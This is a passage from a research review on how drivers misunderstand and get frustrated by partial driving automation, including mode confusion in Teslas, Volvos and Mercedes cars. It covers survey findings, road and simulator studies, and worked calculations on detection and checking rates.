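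Some answers are hard to mark as right or wrong. The question about the accelerator did not distinguish the override itself from the moment the driver releases the pedal. Respondents had also read in the survey's introduction that such actions may turn the automation off, which may have encouraged them to choose "the driver". Few had used a full Level 2 system, so many answers were probably guesses, yet fewer than 3% were "I don't know".

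More than 99% of respondents said they would keep their hands on the wheel after every Level 2 intervention. They could be wrong about the mode and still know what they had to do, at least in their answers. They expected the car to do more at Level 3. After braking, only 51.9% thought the driver would be steering, compared with 76.9% at Level 2.

### Not knowing which functions the car has

Some drivers do not know that their car has a function at all. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, surveyed 1,487 people in the United States in mid-2025 who owned or leased a car from model year 2021 or later. They included only cars for which a consumer catalogue listed both ACC and lane keeping assistance as standard, so they could count every "no" as a mistake. They found that 17.1% wrongly said that their car did not have ACC, and 29.4% that it did not have lane keeping assistance.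 (In some cars this would be the brief corrective kind, not lane centring.)

Respondents were wrong more often about lane keeping assistance than about ACC, but slightly more of them were very or fully confident in their answer about it (77.5%, compared with 73.4% for ACC). Owners of newer cars did better. The predicted share of correct answers about lane keeping assistance rose from about 61% for 2021 cars to over 90% for 2025 cars.

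Mohammad and colleagues also asked people the reasons for their answers. Those who were confident and right most often said that they had used the function. Those who were doubtful and wrong were especially likely to say that they had never tried it or had received no information about it. Because the survey was done only once, it cannot show whether people learn that they have a function by using it or use it because they already know they have it. The catalogue may also be wrong about individual cars. The design could not detect the opposite mistake, believing that the car has a function it lacks, which is more dangerous if the driver waits for help that does not come.

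### Context, vehicle or driver?

Researchers at Delft University of Technology tried to find out which of Novakazi's three layers matters most. Mohammad, Calvert and Hagenzieker (2026), in *I don’t know if I use it*, re-analysed the 838 responses to the transition survey. They looked at people who did not know whether they used ACC, lane keeping assistance or lane departure warning, and calculated a representation ratio for each group:

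Representation ratio = group's share of the unsure respondents / group's share of all respondents

People without a car of their own made up 12.4% of the sample but 21.4% of those who were unsure about ACC, a ratio of about 1.7. Across the three functions, this ratio ranged from 1.7 to 2.9 for people without a car, from 1.6 to 2.5 for people who drove less than 5,000 km a year, and from 1.4 to 1.7 for those aged 18 to 29. The researchers concluded that context has the strongest influence, because people who drive little have fewer chances to learn by trial and error.

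The conclusion depends partly on how they sorted the variables. They counted annual distance and car ownership as context, but both could equally be facts about the driver. The numbers are also small (only nine people without a car were unsure about lane keeping assistance), and the analysis did not include significance tests.

The survey of 1,487 owners gave a different ranking. The type of function and the car's model year had the strongest links with correct answers, and no driver characteristic had a significant link. The two results may be compatible, because the re-analysis measured admitted doubt, while the owner survey measured both doubt and error. Respondents in both studies were less sure about ACC than about lane keeping assistance. Context mattered in the owner survey too, but mainly for confidence. People who drove more on motorways and in free-flowing traffic were surer of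 their answers, so context may influence whether drivers feel unsure more than whether they are wrong.

### What drivers know after using the system

Salehi, Gaspar and colleagues interviewed nine people in Iowa for *Can Drivers Construct Accurate Understanding of Tesla’s Autopilot?* (2025). The participants had commuted for a working week in a loaned Tesla Model S 75D with an early version of Autopilot, probably before 2020. None owned a Tesla or had used Autopilot before, but they had ACC in their own cars and received two training sessions before the week began. Toyota's safety research centre funded the study.

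The interviewers asked what the car would do in various situations, most of which the participants had not encountered. Eight of the nine said that drivers should not use the system on icy roads, mostly because the car would not be able to detect the markings. Only two knew that none of the car's systems would respond to roundabouts, intersections or red lights. Four thought that Autopilot could handle all three, one thought it could handle some of them, and two did not know. The participants had used Autopilot only on a divided highway, as instructed, and many seem to have assumed that it would work as well on city streets. Because the study had only nine participants, it shows that such mistakes occur after training and a week of use, but not how common they are.

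Larger surveys also show gaps in understanding among regular users of these systems. In *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control*, Huang, He and colleagues (2023) surveyed 287 users in China and classed only 27 (9%) as having a relatively strong mental model of ACC and lane centring. They also cite a 2008 survey in which 72% of ACC owners were unaware of some of the system's critical limitations, and a 2021 survey in which 47% of owners had misconceptions, for instance about curves or stationary vehicles. The questions differed too much for these figures to show a trend, but owners evidently do not always understand the system.

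### Where the models disagree

The accounts overlap, but they differ on what causes a driver's wrong belief about what the car is doing. Below are the predictions that follow from each account, some of which the researchers did not state.

| Account | Source of a wrong belief | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual cycle | Expectations that direct attention elsewhere | Drivers who do not expect a drop-out look for it less and miss it more |
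| Counter cycle | Habits that bypass the schema | A strong signal can produce the right response even in a driver who knows little |
| General and applied models | A gap between knowledge and its use | Drivers who do well on a quiz can still be wrong about the current mode |
| Novakazi's model | Expectations from before the drive, combined with how the car behaves | A better display helps less if the driver already holds a wrong belief |
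| Context-first version | Too little exposure | Drivers who cover more distance understand the system better |

The perceptual cycle and the counter cycle differ on how much a driver's knowledge matters in the moment. An experiment could distinguish between them by exposing well-informed and poorly informed drivers to the same unexpected drop-out. If the informed drivers react sooner only when the signal is weak, both accounts are partly right. The study that Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth planned could help, because it would record knowledge, eye movements and driving performance together.

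In the owner survey, people who had used their car for longer were more confident about which functions it had, but not significantly more accurate. People who typically took longer trips were slightly more accurate. Time with the car therefore seems to build confidence more reliably than knowledge, which counts against the simplest form of the context-first view. However, knowing that a function exists is much easier than knowing when it switches off, and exposure may affect the latter differently.

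### Learning by trial and error

Kim and colleagues cite research showing that most buyers receive little or no explanation of the automation when they collect a new car, and that few study the manual. Drivers have to learn the rest by using the automation. To learn a transition rule this way, a driver has to encounter the transition, notice it and work out what caused it.

Merely encountering a rare transition can take a long time. Suppose that a certain kind of drop-out happens on one trip in 200, independently each time. The chance of having met it at least once after n trips is:

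Chance = 1 − (199/200)ⁿ

If a rare event occurs on one trip in 200, a driver has about a 5% chance of encountering it within 10 trips, roughly a working week of commuting. The chance rises to 22% after 50 trips and 87% after 400. If the driver can identify the cause only one time in four, the chance of having learned the rule behind the event after 400 trips falls to 39%. These rates are invented, but they show why drivers learn little about rare events in a week and why people who seldom drive are at a disadvantage.

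Finding the cause is often the hardest part, because the same result can have several causes. In the Volvo XC40, for example, the assistance can stop because the driver has exceeded the stored speed for more than one minute. A driver who takes longer than that to pass a long line of lorries may release the pedal and find that the assistance has gone. Nothing they did at that moment explains it, so they may blame a fault, a hill or the lane change, and then press the button to get the assistance back. Their next few overtakes are short, so everything works and the episode looks like a one-off. They then make the same mistake the next time they pass a long line of lorries.

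The driver in this example has learned to recover from the problem but not to foresee it. If lane centring stops where the lane markings are worn and the driver presses the button just as the markings return, they may even wrongly conclude that pressing the button brings the steering back.

Novakazi's model implies that such mistakes will recur, because the driver's stored model changes only with new information, and "it switched off" provides very little. Novakazi did not test this directly, which would require following the same drivers through repeated transitions of the same kind. The nearest evidence is a 2022 study by Carney and others, cited by Kim and colleagues, in which training improved drivers' understanding of ACC's limitations more than exposure alone did.

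## How drivers mistake the car's mode on the road

Researchers who film drivers or ride along with them have recorded four kinds of mistake. A driver may believe that the automation is on when it is off, or that it is off when it is on. They may also switch it on or off by accident, or know which mode is active but misjudge what they have to do in it, which is called role confusion. Accidental switching is included because it often leads to a wrong belief about the mode, although a driver who notices it at once is not confused.

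| Mistake | What leads to it | How the driver finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Believing it is on when it is off | A failed activation, an unnoticed cancellation or a misread display | The car does not steer or slow down, or the driver looks at the display again |
| Believing it is off when it is on | Only part of the assistance has stopped, or it has resumed by itself | The car speeds up or the wheel resists |
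| Switching it by accident | A touch of the brake, a long press on the accelerator or a slight turn of the wheel | A message or a change in speed, often after a delay |
| Role confusion | Modes that feel alike, or a car that seems to manage well alone | A warning to hold the wheel, or a situation the system cannot handle |

### Believing that the automation is on

Thinking the automation is on when it is off is probably the most dangerous of the four mistakes, because nobody may be steering or braking for a time. Banks, Eriksson and colleagues (2018), in *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, analysed video of 12 drivers in a Tesla Model S P90 with version 7 of Autopilot. Each drove for about 40 minutes on motorways and other public roads in Warwickshire, England, with a safety driver in the passenger seat. All had used ACC or similar assistance before and received a short introduction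 to Autopilot. The researchers counted five cases of mode confusion, in four of the drivers. In all five, the driver thought Autopilot was on when it was off.

The causes of mode confusion included failing to switch Autopilot on properly, cancelling it with a slight turn of the wheel, and misunderstanding the display. One driver used the stalk that activates Autopilot and let go of the wheel, although the display still showed manual driving. The driver looked at the display more closely, saw the mistake and quickly took hold of the wheel again.

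Another driver tested whether Autopilot would take a motorway exit. The driver signalled, asked "will it do it?" and held both hands just off the wheel. A small touch on the wheel cancelled Autopilot, but the driver did not notice and kept their hands hovering. When the car failed to take the exit, the driver took the wheel and told the others, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it". The driver never discovered the mistake and may have judged Autopilot by a test during which it was off.

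In *Driver trust & mode confusion in an on-road study*, Wilson, Yang and colleagues (2020) observed 21 drivers using a Level 2 car in ordinary highway traffic. Some thought the car was still in automated mode when they were driving it themselves. Kim and colleagues, who discuss these results, report that drivers often detected a mode change from the car's speed rather than the display. Some realized the system was off only when the car failed to slow down. The car made a sound when the automation switched off, but drivers still missed an accidental deactivation.

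Speed is a poor signal of the mode because it can take several seconds to become clear. On an open road, a car with ACC off and nobody on the accelerator gradually loses speed, which the driver may notice. In slowing traffic, the same loss of speed looks like the start of normal ACC braking. As an illustration, suppose that a car travelling at 30 m/s is 60 m behind a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s. If coasting makes little difference, the gap closes at 10 m/s and the cars will collide in 6 seconds. The steady braking needed to prevent this, once the gap has shrunk to d metres, is:

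Braking = 10² / 2d

A driver who waits 5 seconds to see whether the car will react has 10 m left and must brake hard, at 5 m/s², whereas braking after 2 seconds would leave 40 m and require only gentle braking, at 1.25 m/s².

Drivers may also wrongly expect the car to return to a previous mode. Kim and colleagues observed this in the 2022 Gothenburg road study, one of the four studies underlying Novakazi's model. The 16 drivers, who all regularly drove cars with ACC, used a modified Volvo XC90 with Pilot Assist and a simulated Level 3 mode. They drove for about 45 minutes on a city highway with an 80 km/h limit, and Level 3 was available for roughly 8 minutes in each direction.

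Three of the 16 drivers were unsure which mode they were in after the car first asked them to take over from Level 3. Two of them had expected the car to return to Level 2, because they had been using it beforehand, but the car had switched to manual driving. The researchers saw no confusion after later requests, so drivers seem to learn easily, from one experience, that the car switches to manual.

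### Believing that the automation is off

A driver can wrongly believe the assistance is off when only part of it has stopped, or when it has resumed by itself after an override. The car may then unexpectedly speed up as the road clears, or turn the wheel.

There is little direct evidence from real roads that drivers mistake the car's mode. Kim and colleagues cite the Warwickshire study by Banks and colleagues as showing that drivers did not realize Autopilot was on, but Banks and colleagues describe only drivers who thought it was on when it was off. Kim and colleagues also mention a 2003 simulator experiment by Furukawa and others, in which some participants predicted that the car would not accelerate even though ACC was active.

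*Level 2 hands-off* (2023), a German research report (FAT series no. 369), gives more detailed evidence. The engineering company fka and its partners, including two university institutes, wrote it for the VDA, the German car industry association. In one of its simulator studies, 58 people each drove for about 45 minutes with one of three Level 2 systems. Two of the systems had a separate ACC mode. When these two reached a limit and prompted the driver to take over, they stopped steering but kept ACC running.

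After the drive, participants judged whether such a request meant that all assistance, including ACC, had stopped. Each had experienced at least four of these requests, but only 35% of those with a hands-on system and 53% of those with a hands-free system correctly answered no. A driver who gets this wrong may take the wheel and expect to control the speed as well, while the car still holds the speed set earlier.

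However, in interviews about each situation, between 70% and 100% of the drivers in every group said they had known which tasks were theirs and which the car would continue to do. Drivers may feel sure about the division of work and still get the rule wrong, or they may handle the situation correctly and then fail to describe it in a questionnaire.

Observers can easily miss it when a driver wrongly thinks that the automation is off. The driver holds the wheel and watches the road, which looks the same on video as careful supervision. The mistake becomes visible only if the car does something unexpected, so the small number of recorded cases is weak evidence that it is rare.

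### Switching the automation by accident

In Gothenburg, three drivers accidentally switched Level 2 off a total of six times, by pressing the brake or holding down the accelerator for too long. They noticed after a while from the display, but did not understand what had happened. One guessed, "Maybe I am pressing something that it does not want me to." All three did it more than once or had the assistance stop repeatedly, which fits the earlier point that drivers can learn to recover from a transition without learning its cause.

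Wilson and colleagues also saw many accidental deactivations caused by trouble with the physical controls. According to Kim and colleagues, these happened early in the drives, so practice probably makes them less common. But a driver who cancels the assistance by reflex, for example by turning the Tesla's wheel slightly, has no reason to check the display afterwards.

Practice may not remove the problem completely. Mica Endsley, who studies how people keep track of automated systems, drove a Tesla Model S for six months and reported problems including mode confusion and unexpected interactions between modes in a 2017 paper. Banks and colleagues take this as a sign that difficulties can persist even in an experienced driver who knows the research, and they think subtle changes in software updates are partly responsible. The paper describes the experience of only one driver, who was looking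 for problems and may have noticed more than an ordinary owner would.

Drivers also try to switch on modes that are not available. The Gothenburg drivers tried 19 times to start Level 3 when the conditions for it were not met, although the researchers had told them that the car would offer it. Kim and colleagues attribute these attempts to four drivers in their text but to 15 in their table of results. Four is more plausible, because *Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025) analysed the same drives and attributed all 37 errors in which drivers did something inappropriate, including these attempts, to only five people.

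Some of the five had read about other automated cars and assumed this one would work the same way. Others were used to switching on ACC whenever they liked. A failed attempt does no harm if the driver notices the failure, but otherwise it leads to the same mistake as that of the Tesla driver who let go of the wheel.

### Role confusion

Drivers can be confused about their role and still supervise the car. In *Levels of What?*, Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues (2021) interviewed the 20 drivers from the 2019 San Francisco road study after about 90 minutes in a modified Volvo XC90. The car's simulated Level 4 mode worked only in congested traffic. The drivers understood that they had to pay constant attention at Level 2 and could do other things at Level 4.

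Drivers were less sure who was in control at Level 2. Some saw control as shared, and one said it was "kind of ambiguous" how much responsibility the system would take. Some also thought that Level 2 needed other vehicles ahead and alongside, which was true only of Level 4. Drivers described these beliefs after the drive, and their descriptions do not show whether anyone acted on them.

In Gothenburg, role confusion may also have affected what drivers did. Five of the 16 took their hands off the wheel in Level 2, 11 times in total, although the researchers had told them that they remained responsible. Three kept their hands on the wheel in Level 3, 12 times in total, and two of them did so whenever Level 3 was on. Holding the wheel unnecessarily is usually harmless, but it can lead to other mistakes. When the car prompted two drivers to take over from Level 3, they moved their hands on the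 wheel instead of pressing the two buttons that would return control. Novakazi and colleagues report that both drivers assumed they had not been holding the wheel correctly, so they had apparently mistaken the request to take over for a reminder to hold the wheel.

A driver who misjudges their role can go a long time without finding out. The Tesla in Warwickshire gave its first visual warning after 60 seconds without hands on the wheel and added a sound 15 seconds later. It gave 20 visual warnings, to 11 of the 12 drivers, and seven of those warnings escalated to a sound. One driver did not react to the visual warning, seemed confused by the sound, and put their hands back after 77 seconds, when the safety driver told them to. Banks and colleagues call this mode confusion, but the driver had switched Autopilot on and it was still running. The driver had missed or misunderstood what the alerts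 required.

### What hands off the wheel can mean

Hands off the wheel are easy to see on video, so researchers often use them as a sign of confusion. The same behaviour can result from several different states of mind:

| Explanation | What the driver believes | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Mode confusion | "The car is in Level 3" | The driver names the wrong mode when asked |
| Ignorance of the rule | "This is Level 2, and I may let go" | The driver names the right mode but the wrong rule |
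| Deliberate testing | "I should hold the wheel, but I want to see what happens" | The hands stay close to the wheel, or the driver announces the test |
| Habit or choice | "I should hold the wheel, but it's fine" | The driver knows both the mode and the rule |

Kim and colleagues consider most of these explanations for the Gothenburg drivers. On two of the 11 occasions, the driver's hands hovered near the wheel, which suggests testing. On the other nine, the drivers let go completely, which fits any row of the table. Kim and colleagues add that a few minutes of Level 3 may have raised drivers' trust in the car, so that they kept letting go of the wheel after returning to Level 2, even if they had noticed the mode change.

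Ignorance of the rule is common enough to explain some of the cases. Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers’ understanding*, showed pictures of car displays to 1,080 people who had used Level 2 systems. When the display gave no information about hands, 82.5% said the driver had to keep them on the wheel most of the time. The other 17.5% said this was unnecessary or they did not know, although the survey's introduction had just told them it was necessary. When the display showed an icon and a written instruction, 94.4% answered correctly.

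But drivers who know the rule also let go of the wheel. In another of fka's simulator studies, about 20 people used a system that required hands on the wheel, yet they had their hands off for an average of 16% of the time Level 2 was active. Participants generally did well on questions about the driver's role, so ignorance probably does not explain all of this. The system waited 15 seconds before its first warning, so drivers could let go briefly without being warned.

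*Mind Over Matter* avoided some of these problems by combining the video with what drivers said during and after the drive. Novakazi and colleagues did not count an action as an error if the driver's comments showed it was a deliberate experiment. This removes only the experiments that drivers mentioned, and an action can be both an error and an experiment. For example, one driver let go of the wheel in Level 2, said "it's not clear when it wants to help me" and remarked that the car was not giving any instruction. Novakazi and colleagues present this as mode confusion, but the driver also seems to have been testing the car to resolve the confusion.

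Novakazi and colleagues count 25 mode confusions, in eight of the 16 drivers. They trace 24 of these to a misunderstanding of what each system was for, which in many cases may be role confusion rather than a wrong belief about the mode, so the total needs careful reading. Kim and colleagues list 26 observations under mode confusion from the same drives. Of these, 23 concern where drivers had their hands (11 with hands off in Level 2 and 12 with hands on in Level 3), and three came after a request to take over. The two totals probably describe mostly the same events and should not be treated as independent findings.

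Hands on the wheel in Level 3 are just as hard to interpret. One driver felt "responsible 100% of the time", and two others referred to the law. Drivers who hold the wheel for these reasons may know exactly which mode is active. Kim and colleagues also suggest lack of trust as a reason. Asking drivers during the trip which mode the car is in and what they have to do would separate most of these explanations, but the question might prompt them to look at the display.

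### Adding Level 3 or hands-free driving

More modes give a driver more chances to choose the wrong one or misjudge the current one. The Gothenburg study cannot show how much Level 3 contributed, because no comparison group drove with Level 2 alone. In a 2018 paper, Anna Feldhütter and others compared drivers' use of Level 2 alone with alternating between Level 2 and Level 3. Kim and colleagues report that alternating reduced mode awareness and led to more mode errors. This is the most direct evidence that adding a level makes confusion more common, and it fits the Gothenburg drivers' comments that the two systems seemed alike.

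With hands-free Level 2, the driver still has to watch the road. Between August 2021 and November 2022, fka studied these systems through a field test near Munich, four simulator studies and a survey of American users. The researchers found no significant difference in mode confusion between hands-on and hands-free systems. Drivers using either system did well on questions about the system and their role. They also rarely let go of the wheel in the wrong mode or tried to switch on Level 2 when it was not available.

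Three things limit this result. Participants read a short manual before driving, but in fka's survey most users either had not consulted the manual or could not name any situation in which they should not use the system. The hands-free systems also monitored the driver's eyes, while the hands-on systems checked only the hands, so the designs differed in more than whether drivers had to hold the wheel. Finally, the simulator groups had about 20 people each, too few to rule out even a threefold difference. If two of 20 drivers in one group and six of 20 in another had been confused, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.24, far from significant.

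A car that offers both hands-on and hands-free Level 2 seems more likely to confuse drivers about the mode than a car with only one. In the field test, some drivers took their hands off the wheel when the hands-free mode was not active, and fka thinks mode confusion may have been the reason, particularly in cars that combined the two. The hands-free function also switched modes often in rain and spray, giving drivers more changes to track. fka's unfavourable conclusion about the combined design is somewhat more credible because the car industry commissioned the work.

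However, leaving out a mode does not always stop drivers from thinking the car has it. One group in the simulator study used a simplified system that was either off or fully on, with no separate ACC mode. Only 37% of them correctly rejected the statement that the car had a mode in which it controlled the speed while the driver steered. Many of them may have assumed that the car worked like others they knew. fka found no significant difference in overall understanding between this system and those with a separate ACC mode, although interviews suggested that the systems with the separate mode caused slightly more uncertainty.

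### How common the mistakes are

None of these studies can show how often ordinary drivers mistake the mode. In Gothenburg, three of 16 drivers (19%) switched Level 2 off by accident. Even if those 16 had been a random sample of all drivers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4% to 46%. In Warwickshire, four of 12 drivers (33%) believed that Autopilot was on when it was off, and under the same assumption the interval would run from about 10% to 65%.

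The studies did not use random samples. The drivers were new to the cars, and the drives were short. In Warwickshire, the video came from an experiment on handing over control, so the researchers repeatedly asked drivers to switch Autopilot on and off. The rate of five confusions in about eight hours of driving therefore does not apply to a commuter who switches it on once and leaves it on. But the passengers may have made drivers more careful. Kim and colleagues think the researchers in their car could have discouraged the kind of trial and error people engage in when alone.

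The number of events is also a poor measure of how many people make a mistake. If one driver lets go of the wheel five times because of a single misunderstanding, a researcher may count five confusions. A driver who is wrong about the mode for ten minutes on a straight, empty road may show no sign of it and not be counted. It is unclear whether these counting errors together make the published figures too high or too low.

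Dangerous cases are rarer still. In the Munich field test, fka rated eight deactivations as dangerous and attributed one to mode confusion. In that case, a hands-free system had switched itself off. Most of the other seven involved roadworks, bumps or too little distance from a crash barrier. The case shows that mode confusion can contribute to a dangerous situation on a real road, but one case is not enough to estimate the risk.

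A car's data may show which mode was active but not what the driver believed, as in the Florida crash. To identify mode confusion as a cause, investigators need further evidence, such as the driver's account or an action that makes sense only in a different mode.

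## How the automation frustrates drivers

The automation can frustrate a driver without putting anyone in danger. The car may speed up when the driver doesn't want it to, a lever may trigger the wrong function, or sunlight may hide the symbol that shows whether the car is steering. These moments also change where the driver looks and what they think about, so a brief annoyance can add to their mental workload.

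### Six drivers thinking aloud

The most detailed account is a 2020 paper by Revell and colleagues, which analyses drives in a Mercedes S-Class, probably built in 2017 or earlier. Six UK drivers, aged 26 to 56, used its ACC (Distronic Plus) and lane centring (Steering Assist). After 20 minutes of training on a test track, each drove a motorway route and a small-town route, each about 20 minutes long, with and without the automation. The drivers spoke their thoughts aloud, with a safety driver in the car. Cameras recorded the road, the display and the driver's hands, and a head-mounted camera showed roughly where the driver was looking.

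The researchers searched the recordings for frustration, confusion and panic, and the paper presents three incidents. Because these were chosen for the driver's being upset, they can show how frustration arises but not how often, and the paper does not compare them with the uneventful parts of the drives. The researchers checked their inferences about what each driver had been thinking with the drivers in person.

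Jaguar Land Rover, a competitor of Mercedes, part-funded the work and employed four of the authors. This could have favoured events that made the Mercedes look bad, although Revell and colleagues say they are not alleging a serious safety failure even in the most alarming incident.

Drivers' discontent probably extended beyond a few bad moments. *Drivers’ interaction with, and perception toward semi-autonomous vehicles in naturalistic settings* (Kim, Revell and colleagues, 2020), a study from the same research programme, found that its eight drivers generally rated usability and acceptance lower for automated than for manual driving.

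### A car that speeds up at the wrong moment

In the first incident, the driver was in the centre lane of the motorway with ACC on, behind a red car, a white car and a lorry. The red car pulled out to overtake the lorry, and the driver signalled to do the same. While he waited for a space in the right-hand lane, the white car also pulled out, and his Mercedes began to accelerate towards the lorry. He braked suddenly. Otherwise, he said, "it would have ploughed into that lorry".

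The ACC was working normally. As an example with invented distances, suppose that the Mercedes was 50 m behind the white car, and that the white car, 5 m long, was 40 m behind the lorry. When the white car left the lane, the gap in front of the Mercedes grew from 50 m to 95 m. An ACC set to keep 50 m has to speed up to close the other 45 m. Revell and colleagues describe the same sequence, and their video shows that the dashboard displayed the vehicles ahead correctly.

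The driver was alarmed because he had expected the car to behave differently. Drivers waiting to overtake a lorry would normally hang back, where it is easier to see past it. This driver now wanted to overtake rather than cruise, but using the indicator did not change how the ACC controlled the speed. Revell and colleagues suggest that he may also have thought of ACC as ordinary cruise control.

Owners do not always recognize such gaps in their knowledge. *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Mason, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,466 drivers for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity. Drivers who had bought their car new rated their understanding of ACC higher than those who had bought used. But a test found no difference between the groups, and both had a "moderate but incomplete" understanding.

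The driver was watching the traffic, as he should have been when about to change lanes. Neither the video nor his comments suggest that he looked at the part of the display that showed the gap. A glance there might have explained the acceleration, but he would have had to look away from the lorry he was approaching. He noticed the change from the car's movement and took it for a fault. Drivers in other road studies also judged the mode by the car's speed.

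The misunderstanding frightened the driver and led to emergency braking, which also switched the ACC off. He completed the overtake manually, remarked that he had not trusted the car, and then had to turn the system back on.

### The wrong stalk

In the second incident, the driver was leaving a car park in town and meant to signal right. He pushed a stalk, looked at the dashboard and found he had switched on the ACC. "I've done that twice now", he said, and complained of "absolutely ridiculous levels of complexity in the controls of this car".

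The driver was frustrated because he knew what he wanted to do but operated the wrong control. The Mercedes has both stalks on the left of the steering wheel, close together and similar in shape. Both move up and down and are designed to be used without looking. Revell and colleagues compare this with the American B-17 bomber, whose pilots confused the flap and landing gear controls in a series of runway crashes.

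Before the slip, the driver was watching a van and planning his turn. The slip made him look at the dashboard and think about the controls while he was pulling out without signalling. Looking at the dashboard was useful, because otherwise he would not have known that the ACC was on.

Revell and colleagues say that all three incidents ended in mode errors. That is a broad use of the term, because this driver moved the wrong stalk rather than choosing an action to suit the wrong mode. But a slip can lead to mode confusion if nobody notices it. Other participants made the opposite mistake and signalled when they meant to start the ACC. A driver who does this without checking may approach slower traffic expecting the car to brake. If the ACC is already running, a driver who moves its stalk by mistake changes the set speed and may not notice until the road clears.

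### Green or grey?

The third driver understood the system better than some of the others. On the motorway in bright sunshine, he switched the ACC back on behind a lorry and wanted to know whether the car was steering as well. The Mercedes shows this with a steering-wheel symbol, which is green when lane centring is active and grey when it is not. The symbol's shape stays the same, and it is much smaller than the speedometer.

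The driver thought the symbol was green, then saw grey, then changed his mind again: "I think it's green now, no it's not." He took off his sunglasses, which made the display easier to read but probably made the bright road harder to look at. Eventually the symbol turned green and he took his hands off the wheel.

Here an unreadable display caused the frustration, and the effect on attention was the opposite of that in the overtaking incident. Revell and colleagues sorted the driver's comments into thoughts, actions and observations of the world. Six of the eight observations were about whether the assistance was on, one was about the car's speed, and only one ("lots of traffic") was about other road users.

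This count is a rough guide to where the driver was looking, because people can watch the traffic while talking about something else, and how the comments were sorted is debatable. For example, a comment about keeping the set distance from the vehicle in front was counted as being about actions. The driver's own statement that he was "spending too much time looking at the green steering wheel" when he should have been watching the traffic is better evidence.

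He knew he was unsure of the mode, so he was not confused about it in the strict sense, which requires a firm belief that is wrong. The same poor display can leave an unsure driver looking at it again and again, while a driver who wrongly feels sure that the car is steering has no reason to look.

### From an unclear mode to repeated checking

A driver who is unsure which mode the car is in has to find out, because the mode determines how much they must steer. They look at the mode symbol, and if they cannot read it, they look again. After each look, they have to work out again what the traffic around them is doing. Even when they read the symbol correctly, the car can change mode by itself a moment later.

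A simple calculation shows how the checks add up. Suppose that the mode changes at random, on average once every T seconds, and that the driver relies only on looking at the display. If they accept a small chance p that the mode has changed since they last looked, the time between looks can be at most about:

Checking interval ≈ p × T

*ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025), by the American motoring organization AAA, tested five 2024 cars on congested highways around Los Angeles. The cars covered 1,708 miles in about 81 hours. In the three that required hands on the wheel, adaptive cruise control, lane centring or both switched off about once every 62 minutes. The two hands-free cars asked drivers to put their hands back on the wheel about once every 15 minutes.

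A driver who accepts a 1% chance of being out of date about the car's mode would have to look about every 37 seconds in the hands-on cars. In the other two, they would have to look about every 9 seconds to keep up with the changes between hands-free and hands-on driving. If each look takes 1 second, drivers would spend nearly 3% of the drive looking in the hands-on cars and 11% in the other two. If glare stretches each look to 3 seconds, the figures rise to about 8% and 33%.

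Real drivers do not need to check this often if they can rely on the car to alert them. They can also save their checks for likely trouble spots. AAA found that the hands-free cars often prompted drivers to put their hands on the wheel where lane markings were worn or on curves at higher speeds, typically without giving the reason.

AAA observed that drivers could miss the icons and sounds that signal a deactivation, "particularly when the driver is actively looking at the road". But drivers who watch the display to catch a mode change may miss something in the traffic. A driver who has missed an alert before has good reason to check the display more often, which adds work even on drives when the mode never changes.

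Restarting the assistance adds to the driver's work. In AAA's test, the ACC failed to move off after a stop 71 times, 70 of them in the hands-on cars. Each time, the driver had to act and then confirm the new mode. In cars that cancel lane centring whenever the driver steers, restarting can become a regular chore. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, researcher Alexandra Mueller says it is "a pain to reactivate the system again and again".

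The evidence that this doubt creates extra work is uneven. The driver in the sun shows that unclear information can lead to repeated checking, and the calculation shows that frequent checks take up a noticeable share of a drive. Drivers in another AAA road test, reported by CBT News, said that monitoring the assistance raised their workload, but they were describing supervision as a whole. A direct test would vary how readable the mode symbol is, count the glances at it and measure workload separately.

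### Stress from the car's steering

Drivers can dislike what the car does even when they know which mode it is in. In 2017, University of Utah researchers reported on ten people, average age 25, who had never driven with ACC or lane keeping assistance. The participants drove a 2016 Honda Accord for about an hour, including 40 minutes on highways. For part of the drive they followed a research car that varied its speed between 60 and 70 mph. They rated each function on 10-point scales before and after the drive.

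Drivers' stress ratings rose significantly for the lane keeping function but not for ACC. In their comments, drivers objected when the car kept to a different part of the lane than they would have chosen. They came to trust ACC more and rated it easier to use. The researchers suggest that people accepted ACC more readily because they already knew ordinary cruise control.

A clearer mode display would not fix this complaint, because drivers can see that the steering assistance is on and still feel the car pulling away from where they want it. Each time, they have to decide whether to correct the car, and if correcting it cancels the assistance, they also have to turn it back on.

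Participants gave the first stress rating before they had used the function, so the change is between what they expected and what they experienced. It does not show that stress built up steadily during the hour. Nobody drove the same route manually for comparison. The study made 14 comparisons (seven scales for each of two functions), and if nothing had changed, an average of about 0.7 of them would be significant by chance. The stress result, t(9) = 2.7, has a p-value of about 0.02, which would not be significant after a strict correction for 14 tests. The drivers' comments make the finding more believable, but it needs to be confirmed in a larger study.

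### Why Tesla users switch the automation off

Longer experience does not remove these frustrations. Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, analysed interviews with 103 Tesla users about when and why the automation switched off, whether they did it themselves or the car did. Most had used both Autopilot and FSD Beta, a test version of a Level 2 system that also worked on ordinary streets. Nordhoff sorted the reasons into 35 categories, including these:

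| Reason | Mentions | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failure | 138 | The driver took over before the car could make a mistake |
| Passenger discomfort | 28 | Passengers disliked the car's behaviour or the lack of control |
| Harsh braking | 25 | The car braked suddenly, sometimes on an empty road |
| Unnatural driving | 22 | The car did something the driver would not have done |
| Frustration and stress | 17 | The driver found it easier to drive without the system |
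| Wrong force on the wheel | 10 | The driver cancelled the system by accident |
| No apparent reason | 8 | The system switched off and the driver did not know why |
| Missed supervision | 6 | The system switched off although the driver was supervising |

Frustration and stress make up only 17 of the 1,159 mentions across all categories, or about 1.5%. This probably understates their importance, because an annoyed driver may describe the swerve or the sudden braking and leave out the feeling. Nordhoff used a program that counted a mention when two relevant terms appeared close together, so the numbers measure how often certain words occurred together, not how many drivers were frustrated.

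One driver found FSD Beta annoying, though not unsafe, because it needed supervision: "I don't want to babysit the car, so I'd rather just drive myself." Another had trouble with the check for hands on the wheel because the force needed to satisfy it could also cancel Autopilot. Like the driver who used the wrong stalk, this driver caused something they didn't intend.

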